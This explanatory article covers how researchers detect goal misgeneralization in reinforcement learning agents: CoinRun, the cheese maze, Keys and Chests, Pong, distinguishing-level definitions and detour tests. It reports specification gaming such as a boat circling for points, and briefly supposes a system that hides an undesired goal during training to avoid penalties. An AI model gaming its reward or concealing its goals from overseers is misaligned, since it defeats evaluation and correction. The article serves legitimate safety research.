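# Stress testing AI agents with environment settings chosen to expose suspected proxy goals

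## Why a wrong goal can pass every ordinary test

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. It can happen whenever something else in training coincided with the reward. In the best-known example, a coin always lay at the right end of a video game level during training. The agent learned to run right, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it. Investigators look for such goals by guessing what the agent may have learned to pursue, then changing the environment so that the guessed goal and the intended one require different behavior. Much of the work uses small games and mazes, where a tester can set every feature of the environment and count the agent's actions.

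### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game character or a robot, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happened. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the start of an introduction to the field, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Here the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that behavior that brought more reward becomes more likely. The return is the total reward over one attempt, or episode. Researchers often use a discounted return, in which a reward received t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1.

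return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The environment can vary between episodes. A level is one specific environment with every feature fixed, including the layout, the obstacles and the position of the coin. The training distribution gives the probability of drawing each level during training. Standard training searches for a policy that maximizes average return over this distribution. Levels that are never drawn have no weight in the average, so a policy can do anything in them without lowering its average return.

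### Two goals, one score

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles, some moving, lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin gives a reward of 10 and always lies at the right end, next to a wall.

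A policy that heads for the coin wherever it is and a policy that ignores the coin and heads for the right end of the level can both play this game well. In training levels the coin is always at the right end, so both policies clear the same obstacles and collect it. With γ at 0.999, the value that Cobbe and colleagues used, a coin worth 10 that the character reaches after 100 steps counts for about 9 under either policy. The two policies also earn equal returns in every other level that training can draw, so their averages are equal. Training relies only on reward, which doesn't favor the coin-seeker. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*: if, in some level, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one, then training in that level never discourages the wrong goal.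 The network's behavior then depends on other things, mostly on which goal is easier to learn with that kind of network and training method.

The usual precaution is to test an agent on levels it has never seen, and Cobbe and colleagues did this unusually carefully. They built CoinRun because researchers often tested game-playing agents on the same levels used for training, which hides memorization. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on about two million levels drawn from a practically unlimited supply. Then they scored each agent on unseen levels, averaging over 10,000 episodes. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and some of that gap remained even at 16,000.

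This design can detect an agent that has memorized its levels, but not one that has learned to go right. The test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, in which every coin is at the far right, so another two million such levels would not help.

Varied training levels do not by themselves prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Cobbe and others later introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its generators vary the layout of a level, the graphics, and where and when enemies and other objects appear. Langosco and colleagues found that agents could train on this variety and still learn the wrong goal, because the coin was always at the end of the level. They list a diverse training environment among the preconditions of the failure. Without diversity,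 an agent tends to memorize sequences of moves, and then it cannot act sensibly anywhere new, whatever its goal.

### Competent failure and incompetent failure

The intended goal is what the designers reward in training and want the agent to pursue everywhere. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behavior in training but not in some other situations. In CoinRun, the intended goal is "get the coin", and "go right" is a proxy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal. A capability failure occurs when an agent can no longer act competently in a new situation. In slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues show that changing the contrast of the image the agent receives causes a capability failure in CoinRun.

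Here, "goal" describes behavior, and using the word doesn't require supposing that a CoinRun network has an aim in mind. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "appears to optimize" a different reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues write of policies that behave as if they were pursuing the proxy.

The score alone does not separate the two failures. A character that dies on an obstacle earns 0, and so does one that crosses the whole level without a scratch and misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore propose a formal criterion, which compares two explanations of the path an agent took. Under one explanation the agent was heading for some goal; under the other it was a mere device, following a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over its possible versions:

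P(path | agent) = sum over goals R of P(path | R) × P(R)

P(path | device) = sum over rules d of P(path | d) × P(d)

Under this definition, an agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low but its paths are more probable, on average, under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tried the criterion in a small grid world with four possible moves, counting every accessible square as a possible goal. One policy kept walking to the square where the goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was a goal-directed agent. It gave about 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a single route and moved at random once its starting square changed. The definition therefore works as intended, at least on a grid, but they concede that in larger environments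 the computation quickly becomes intractable and a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. The calculation also requires someone to list the possible goals beforehand. This is easy when each goal is a square on a small board, but it is much less clear what to list for a game seen through pixels.

As in CoinRun, agents in other environments can act coherently in situations for which training never settled a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair. Training had not determined what the agents should do with most of these pairs, but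 their choices followed a pattern, which they would not have done if the agents had been merely confused. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted on some of the pairs, and those scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

The term "goal misgeneralization" is fairly recent. Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* distinguished "objective robustness", roughly whether an agent's apparent goal holds up outside training, from "capability robustness", roughly whether its skill does. An early version of the CoinRun work followed this usage and described an "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah of DeepMind then proposed the current term. Shah and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and Langosco and colleagues adopted it the same year, partly to keep the field from having two terms for one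 phenomenon.

### Why the competent failure is the worrying one

According to Langosco and colleagues, the only risk from an agent that has lost its competence is that it causes accidents. An agent that stays competent but has the wrong goal can use everything it learned to reach states its designers would never have wanted, with no obvious limit to how bad those states are.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, describes an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the correct order. During training, a second, expert agent visited them in that order, and the learner found that following it earned reward. The researchers then swapped the expert for an agent that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The learner followed that one just as closely and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the penalties.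 An agent that had simply become disoriented would presumably have incurred fewer penalties. The researchers had not set out to build this example, which came out of earlier work on agents that learn from one another.

Shah and colleagues also extend the worry to a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal and is clever enough to know that showing it would bring a penalty. Such a system would behave in training exactly as the intended one does. A CoinRun agent can pass its tests without being that clever, because no level it meets gives it a chance to fail.

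### A correct reward is not enough

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with the older, more familiar problem of a badly written reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire and hit other boats, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the general phenomenon as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a robot arm that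 was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

The reward in CoinRun doesn't have this flaw. It rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, wherever the coin is. Langosco and colleagues use the score to distinguish the two failures. When the reward is wrong, the agent misbehaves but scores high, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores low on the reward that trained it. A better reward would have fixed the boat race but not CoinRun, where the problem was which levels the agent trained on.

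The line between a misgeneralized goal and a badly specified reward is less sharp than this makes it sound. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition a game that always puts the coin on the right is badly specified. In other cases, nobody can say what the reward would have been. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to *Goal Misgeneralization*, discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned from human ratings and would explain in detail how to rob a grocery store. The model may have been competently pursuing the wrong goal, or the raters may have favored such answers, since they were instructed to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. The InstructGPT researchers guessed that some raters would have rated the answer highly and some would not. The post suggests asking whether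 the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the goal misgeneralized; if not, the reward was at fault. The post also predicts that this question will get harder to answer as systems grow more complicated. In CoinRun the answer is clear from the rules, which is a good reason to study the problem there.

### Changing the level and watching

A tester can't tell the two goals apart on familiar levels, so they have to leave the training distribution deliberately. The tester picks an environment parameter, a feature of the environment they can set, and gives it a value at which the goals call for different actions. In CoinRun, the obvious parameter is the coin's position. If the coin is on a ledge halfway along, within reach but off the direct route, an agent that seeks the coin will climb up to it, while an agent that runs right will pass underneath. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call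 a level "distinguishing" if, roughly, some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly by the intended goal there. The tester watches where the agent goes and how well it copes with the obstacles, because an agent that dies on the way reveals little about its goal.

To design such a test, the tester must first guess which proxy goal the agent may have learned. Moving the coin is the obvious test for someone who already suspects that the agent's goal depends on position. A tester who suspected color would have repainted the coin and left it at the right end. The right-running agent would very likely have collected it as usual, and the tester would have wrongly concluded that it had learned the intended goal.

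Even a good guess can leave the proxy unclear. Langosco and colleagues supposed that their agent had learned to go right, but they point out that an agent drawn to the tall wall at the end of the level would behave in much the same way. This ambiguity hardly mattered for showing that the failure exists, because an agent that competently runs past the coin is not pursuing the coin, whatever its real target is. It matters far more when an agent passes, because a pass is evidence only against the goals that the tester thought to separate from the intended one, so its value depends on how well people can guess what a network has learned.

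## Listing the goals an agent might have learned instead

Before listing candidate goals, a tester can consider two conditions that Langosco and colleagues say are necessary for an agent to learn a proxy goal. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but correlate much less, or even negatively, in the test. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal.

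These conditions are also easy to meet. Almost every real task needs varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. But a tester can't tell from them which of the possible goals an agent will learn, so the tester also needs some idea of which goals are likely.

### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. They suggest that a proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the type of network picks up more readily. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often than it receives the reward. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love, and who eat far more often than they have children. They also cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who noted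 that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy for it.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, argues that agents might tend to learn simple goals over complex ones. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, and a simple goal presumably constrains fewer of them. In a space with three parameters, a goal that fixes one of them leaves a surface of networks that pursue it, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. A training method that moves through the space is more likely to reach the surface. By this reasoning, a CoinRun agent should learn "go to the end of the level" sooner than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The post presents this as a guess and suggests experiments, but reports no results.

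Simplicity is an imperfect way to rank candidates, because a goal that takes few words to state may be hard for a network to compute from pixels, and one that takes many words may be easy. Evidence about the particular kind of agent is more useful. Brown and Young, for example, could predict much of what their maze agents preferred from the agents' training history. Without such evidence, simplicity and density are reasons to put a candidate near the top of the list, but their absence is not a reason to leave one off.

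### Four kinds of proxy

The experiments of Langosco and colleagues illustrate four kinds of proxy. In CoinRun the proxy is a direction, since the agent learned to move right. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, it is a location, since the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training and the agent learned to go there. In a second maze game, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location could not be a proxy. A feature of the line's appearance still could, because the agent could recognize the line by color or by shape and training never required a choice between them. The fourth kind is an instrumental goal, a step toward the reward that the agent keeps pursuing when it no longer helps.

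Their example of an instrumental goal comes from Keys and Chests, a maze game they adapted from the Procgen game Heist. The agent collects keys by reaching them. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

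The rules of the game were the same in both, but the value of a key was not. The number of chests an agent can open is limited by whichever object is scarcer:

most chests the agent can open = min(number of keys, number of chests)

With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key can open a chest, and an agent that concentrates on finding keys will come across plenty of chests on the way. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half of the keys are useless, and collecting them delays opening the remaining chests, which lowers the discounted return.

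The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this partly because picking up keys is a denser signal than opening chests. Every opened chest uses up a key, so the agent must pick up keys at least as often as it opens chests, and always beforehand. Unlike reaching the right end of the level in CoinRun, collecting keys never matched the reward exactly, even in training, so a tester who lists only exact matches would leave it out.

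Researchers had suggested these games before anyone trained agents on them. Matthew Barnett proposed Keys and Chests in a 2019 forum post, and the cheese maze implements an idea that Evan Hubinger posted the same year. In another 2019 post, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger had outlined the general method of training an agent in an environment with several "simple, obvious objectives" that explain the reward equally well, then testing it in environments that distinguish between them. In these cases, researchers started with a suspected proxy and built the environment around it. A tester given a finished environment has a harder job, because nobody designed it around a proxy for them to find.

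### Features that stay the same throughout training

Some proxies depend on a circumstance that people wouldn't normally think of as part of the task. In the monster gridworld from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and a collision with a monster costs 1 point unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to favor shields until the monsters are gone, and apples after that.

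The researchers varied the episode length. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. By the end of these longer episodes, trained agents had often destroyed every monster, but this agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a board without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

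*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists five goals that the agent trained on short episodes might have learned:

- collect apples
- collect shields
- collect shields and apples
- collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples
- collect exactly five shields, then collect apples

Training rules out the first two goals, since an agent that ignores shields gets caught by monsters and one that ignores apples scores nothing. The other three might do about equally well in 25 steps. The agent's behavior in the longer test best fits "collect shields and apples", though it collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples than that goal would suggest. *Goal Misgeneralization* places the agent in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. A list of sharply defined goals can leave out such mixtures.

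In the colored-sphere case, which DeepMind calls cultural transmission, the parameter was the partner's route, which was correct in training and wrong in the test. The researchers also changed how long the partner stayed. It dropped out at random during some training episodes, so the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres, but it stayed throughout the test. When following a partner on the wrong route, the agent did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

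Another case from *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how easy it is to overlook a constant. The researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for, so the number of unknowns never varied. When the researchers then gave it expressions with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked a question first, for instance what 6 was.

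In the other case, an agent earned points by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more points. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, before it learned to leave enough standing. No tester had changed the environment; the trees had lasted only because the agent was bad at chopping. A tester therefore also has to consider which seemingly fixed conditions the agent will change as it improves.

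### Where the guesses come from

The most systematic way to find candidates is to list everything that was constant in training or correlated with the reward. For a small game, a tester can do this by reading the code that generates the levels. The method misses whatever the tester does not notice, and outside small games the list could be endless. *Goal Misgeneralization* mentions the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap clean water as conditions that stay fixed while today's systems train. It calls anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity a core difficulty. Even in image classification, people have missed clearly visible features. One system for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

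Recordings of the agent can suggest goals that few people would think of beforehand. The game screen in Keys and Chests displays the agent's inventory in the top-right corner, and Langosco and colleagues report that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys shown there. Recordings of ordinary training levels are much less useful, because the intended goal and the proxy produce the same behavior there. The choice of recordings also matters. The website for *Goal Misgeneralization* labels some of its videos as cherry-picked and shows randomly selected ones next to them, so that viewers can see how typical the striking cases are.

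Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They can draw attention to an object the tester had ignored, but they can also point to the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues made such maps for a CoinRun agent with an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the future return and helps to train the actor. The maps showed that the wall at the end of the level affected the critic's estimate at least as much as the coin did, which suggested that the agent was drawn to the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The maps gave useful information about the critic, but the actor had learned a different proxy.

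*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use these maps for game-playing agents and found that the explanations drawn from them are often subjective and impossible to falsify. It recommends using the maps to explore, then changing the game to test any hypothesis that results. That suits a tester who only wants candidate goals, but it doesn't help when a map looks reasonable and so raises no suspicion, as happened with Pong.

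In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the agent controls one of them. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that importance maps for ordinary neural network agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would hope. They also trained another kind of agent and converted its policies into decision trees, which are human-readable series of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. The tree for Pong chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This was possible because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. According to Delfosse and colleagues, nobody had known about this, although Pong is among the most familiar games in the field.

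Delfosse and colleagues checked the finding by making the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play, so the neural networks shared the dependence that the tree had revealed. When the researchers retrained the readable agent without the opponent among its inputs, it could play whether or not the opponent was visible. The invisible-paddle test shows that the agents relied on the wrong cue, but it is weaker evidence about their goals, because an agent whose goal is to line up with the other paddle has nothing to line up with. The researchers also built a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This version separates the goals better because following the ball and following the paddle then require different moves.

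A decision tree can also be the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes a method for training such a tree directly by reinforcement learning and applies it to DistShift, a small grid world with lava. In training, the goal square was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this level every time, but its tree contained little more than rules for keeping an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and for not stepping into lava. Marton could therefore predict from the tree, before running any test, that the agent would struggle in changed levels, and it did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. A new agent trained with both in random positions recognized the goal and walked to it.

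Marton presents the case, which first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), as an example of goal misgeneralization. By the definitions used here, though, it looks more like a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal. The case still shows how reading a policy can suggest a candidate goal, here "follow the wall", that a tester might not have thought of.

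Converting a trained network into a readable tree can change its behavior, and Marton found large drops in score after such conversions. Training the tree directly avoids that problem but can produce a less skilled agent. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Marton's trees scored −57 on average and an ordinary neural network scored 241. The trees for Pong were also limited to a fixed set of objects and relations, such as distance and speed, that people had supplied. A tree can't refer to a feature outside that set, so people still have to guess in advance which features might matter.

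### A worked list for CoinRun

CoinRun is simple enough to work through by hand. The table lists features that an agent could pursue instead of the coin and still do well in training, along with the environment parameter that would break each feature's link with the reward.

| Feature | Why it correlates with reward in training | Parameter that would break the correlation | Can the tester set it? |
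|---|---|---|---|
| Movement to the right | The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right | The direction of the level, with the start on the right and the coin on the left | Yes, by mirroring the level, but the agent may lack practice at going left |
| The end of the level | The coin is always there | The coin's horizontal position | Yes, as in the tests by Langosco and colleagues |
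| The wall at the end | The coin is always next to it | The distance between the coin and the wall | Yes, by moving the coin; a permeable wall then helps to tell this goal from movement to the right |
| The coin's color, whatever the object | The coin always has the same color | The color of the coin and of other objects | Yes, by changing the game's graphics |
| The reward itself | The coin always gives 10 points and nothing else gives any | The event that produces the reward | Yes, but the agent has no way to perceive the change |

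Moving the coin to the middle of a level distinguishes the intended goal from the first three candidates, but not those three from one another, because all three lead the agent past the coin to the right. It also doesn't test the fourth candidate, because an agent that pursues anything of the coin's color will collect the coin wherever it is.

The last candidate is the hardest to test. A CoinRun agent receives only an image of the game, and its network doesn't change after training, so moving the reward from the coin to a crate would not affect its behavior, whatever its goal. The candidate still belongs on the list because *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*,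 Hubinger proposed testing a related goal by including the most recent reward in what the agent observes during training, then altering the displayed number in the test and measuring whether the agent pursues the old reward or the displayed one.

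## Choosing settings in which the candidate goals disagree

A list of candidate goals is useful only if the tester can find levels in which the goals lead to different behavior. Many changes to a level that look promising don't produce such a difference, and a level that separates the intended goal from one proxy may leave two other proxies indistinguishable. The tester can check much of this before running the agent by working out what each goal would require in a given level.

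### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define precisely when a level can count against a proxy goal. They treat a goal as a reward function, so the same maze has one set of returns under the intended goal R and another under the proxy goal R′. Let V(π; L, R) be the expected discounted return of policy π in level L under goal R, and let best(R, L) be the set of policies with the highest such return. A level is non-distinguishing if

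best(R′, L) ⊆ best(R, L)

In words, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. For the opposite case, the definition uses a constant C, zero or greater, which sets how large a loss has to be before it counts. Let best_C(R, L) be the set of policies whose return under R is at most C below the highest. A level is C-distinguishing if

best(R′, L) ⊈ best_C(R, L)

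This means that at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than C by the intended goal. The loss is the policy's regret in that level:

regret(π; L) = highest possible return under R in L − V(π; L, R)

Every level belongs to exactly one of the two classes when C is 0, but when C is larger, some levels belong to neither because pursuing the proxy there causes a loss greater than 0 but no greater than C.

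In a maze, for example, the intended goal might give a mouse a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, while the proxy goal gives it 1 for reaching a certain corner for the first time. The discount factor is 0.99, and a reward on the first move counts in full, so cheese ten moves away is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. If this cheese lies off the route to the corner, a policy that goes to the corner and stays there is best for the proxy goal but never gets the cheese. Its regret under the intended goal is therefore about 0.91, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below that.

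The definition's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", with "possibly" included because other policies that are equally good for the proxy goal may do much better on the true goal. The proxy goal rewards reaching the corner only once, so a mouse that has reached it loses nothing under that goal by fetching the cheese afterwards. If the corner is 12 moves from the start and the cheese is 16 moves beyond that, this second policy gets the cheese on move 28. Its return is 0.99²⁷, about 0.76, and its regret is only 0.15. This mouse would pass a test that only checked whether the cheese was gone, so a tester would have to watch its path to see that it visits the corner first.

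The two goals also play different roles in the definitions. Suppose that every shortest route to the corner runs through the cheese, and that the episode continues after the mouse eats it. Any policy that is best for reaching the corner then also collects the cheese as early as possible. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, and seeing the mouse eat the cheese doesn't show which goal it was pursuing. The reverse isn't true, because a mouse that eats the cheese and stops has done as well as possible under the intended goal but earned nothing under the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept this asymmetry because they want to know whether training in a level would discourage the proxy goal, and training in this level would not.

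*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a symmetric notion, "goal-environment ambiguity", which requires two goals to have the same best policies throughout training. The level with cheese on the way to the corner would not meet that stricter condition, so a tester can learn a little from how the mouse behaves there. A mouse that stops at the cheese is evidently not trying to reach the corner. A mouse that continues to the corner is harder to interpret, because any behavior is consistent with the intended goal once the cheese is gone.

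Small changes to the rules can change whether a level is distinguishing. If only some of the shortest routes to the corner pass through the cheese, the level is distinguishing, because some policy that is best for reaching the corner will miss the cheese. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, eating the cheese ends the episode, so cheese that blocks the only way to the corner makes the corner unreachable. Every policy then earns nothing under the proxy goal, so every policy, including standing still, is technically best for it, and the level counts as distinguishing. Yet an agent that had learned to head for the corner would probably walk straight into the cheese, just as an agent that had learned to seek cheese would. If there is a way around the cheese, an agent heading for the corner has to avoid the cheese to get there, so watching it would be very informative about which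 goal it had learned.

A level where walls completely block off the cheese is useless for training, because all policies earn zero reward there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted levels in their experiments, they ignored such special cases and checked only whether the cheese was in the corner, which they describe as approximately correct.

The same classification applies to two other mazes. In one, the cheese lies on a dish and the proxy goal is to reach the dish, so moving the two apart makes most levels distinguishing. In the other, a version of Keys and Chests, levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing, while levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are only approximately non-distinguishing. An agent that goes for keys first will do well in the latter, but presumably not always perfectly.

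### Separating three candidates in CoinRun

With more than two candidates, a tester can write down what an agent with each goal would do in each setting and look for a setting where all the predictions differ. The table does this for three goals in CoinRun: reaching the coin, moving right, and reaching the wall at the end of the level and staying there. It assumes that a coin placed mid-level is off the direct route, so an agent running past doesn't touch it by accident. The predictions also depend on the fact that touching the coin ends the episode.

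| Setting | "Coin" | "Right" | "Wall" | Goals it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, solid wall (as in training) | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | None |
| Coin in mid-level, solid wall | Takes the coin | Passes the coin and stops at the wall | Passes the coin and stops at the wall | "Coin" from the other two |
| Coin at the end, wall the agent can walk through | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | None |
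| Coin in mid-level, wall the agent can walk through | Takes the coin | Passes the coin, goes through the wall and keeps going | Passes the coin and stays at the wall | All three |

Only the last setting separates all three goals. Making only the wall permeable does not separate "right" from "wall", because the coin lies just in front of the wall and the episode ends before the agent can show what it would do there. Moving only the coin does not separate them either, because a solid wall stops an agent with either goal at the same place. A tester who tried the two changes one at a time would never separate these two goals, however many episodes they ran.

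The table doesn't cover every candidate. Testing a goal based on the coin's color, for example, would require another setting with other objects of the same color. But the number of settings need not grow as fast as the number of candidates. If each setting has two possible outcomes, n settings can separate at most 2ⁿ goals, so three well-chosen settings might be enough for eight. As the wall shows, the difficulty is finding settings that together produce a different combination of outcomes for each goal.

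### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent mostly ran past a coin placed mid-level, but this left open whether its goal was "right" or "wall". They examined the agent's actor separately from its critic, the part that estimates future return.

For the critic, they compared its average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had therefore learned to predict reward from the end of the level rather than from the coin that provides it, as its attribution maps had suggested.

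The permeable wall tested whether the actor followed the critic's estimates. If it did, it should have stayed at the wall or come back after passing through, but it did neither in any of the 114 cases. In a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked at around the 35th time step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and fell as the agent continued to the right.

So the actor's goal fits "right", and the critic's estimates fit "wall". Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since the actor learned an imperfect stand-in for what the critic valued, which was itself an imperfect stand-in for the coin. This is more surprising because the two share the convolutional network that processes the image and differ only in the layers above it. They probably diverged because training never pushed the actor to match the critic beyond the wall.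 No training episode continued past that point, so an actor that always moved right and one that stopped at the wall would have received the same corrections.

Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

The interpretation of the experiment depends on what the "wall" goal means. If the goal were only to touch the wall once, the agent would have nothing left to do afterwards, and continuing to the right would be as good as any other action. We might expect such an agent to wander or turn back at least sometimes, so the result of 114 cases out of 114 still favors "right", but it is weaker evidence against this version of the goal than against the goal of staying at the wall.

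### The detour test

A table of predictions treats each goal as all or nothing, but an agent may pursue several things to different degrees. Brown and Young, whose maze agents chose between two objects at a time, could describe these degrees with scores. In their model, the probability that an agent picks object A over object B depends only on the difference between the two objects' scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

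Equal scores give each object a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring object about 73%. The model reduces each agent's 276 pairings to 24 scores. It would fail if an agent's preferences were circular, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Brown and Young also recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, to avoid mistaking a lack of interest or a failure to navigate for a preference.

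Testers can also use distance to measure how much an agent cares about an object. An agent that picks up something on its route may not care about it, like the corner-seeking mouse that eats the cheese in its path. If the agent goes out of its way for the object, and gives up time or something else it wants, the object presumably matters to it. In a detour test, the tester therefore places several suspected targets so that approaching one means moving away from another, and varies the distances.

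Discounting makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose that a mouse values the cheese at 1 and some other object at v, and that eating the cheese ends the episode. The cheese is d moves away. Fetching the other object first means reaching it on move a and delays the cheese by k moves. The detour is worthwhile if the value of the object exceeds the loss from the delay:

γ^(a−1) × v > γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ^k), or v > γ^(d−a) × (1 − γ^k)

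Suppose γ is 0.99 and the cheese is ten moves away. If the object is five moves away and fetching it delays the cheese by four moves, the detour is worthwhile when v is above about 0.04. If the object is 12 moves away and the delay is 20 moves, v has to be above about 0.19. A mouse that makes the first detour but not the second therefore values the object at between about 4% and 19% of the cheese. These figures are a rough scale, because a trained network may not weigh delays in exactly this way.

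The agent in Keys and Chests failed a natural version of this test when it went out of its way for keys it could never use. Testers should also leave out cases that can't distinguish between the candidate goals. In a maze where an agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, Langosco and colleagues excluded episodes in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem, because touching the line in those episodes was not evidence that the agent preferred it.

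An agent that never makes even a short detour to reach the object probably doesn't care about it, but the tester first has to check that the agent can get there. The tester can do this by putting the object in a level by itself, or by putting something the agent is known to want in the same place.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior, usually assuming that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. A long-standing problem is that many reward functions explain the same behavior equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the part of this problem that experiments can solve from the part they can't.

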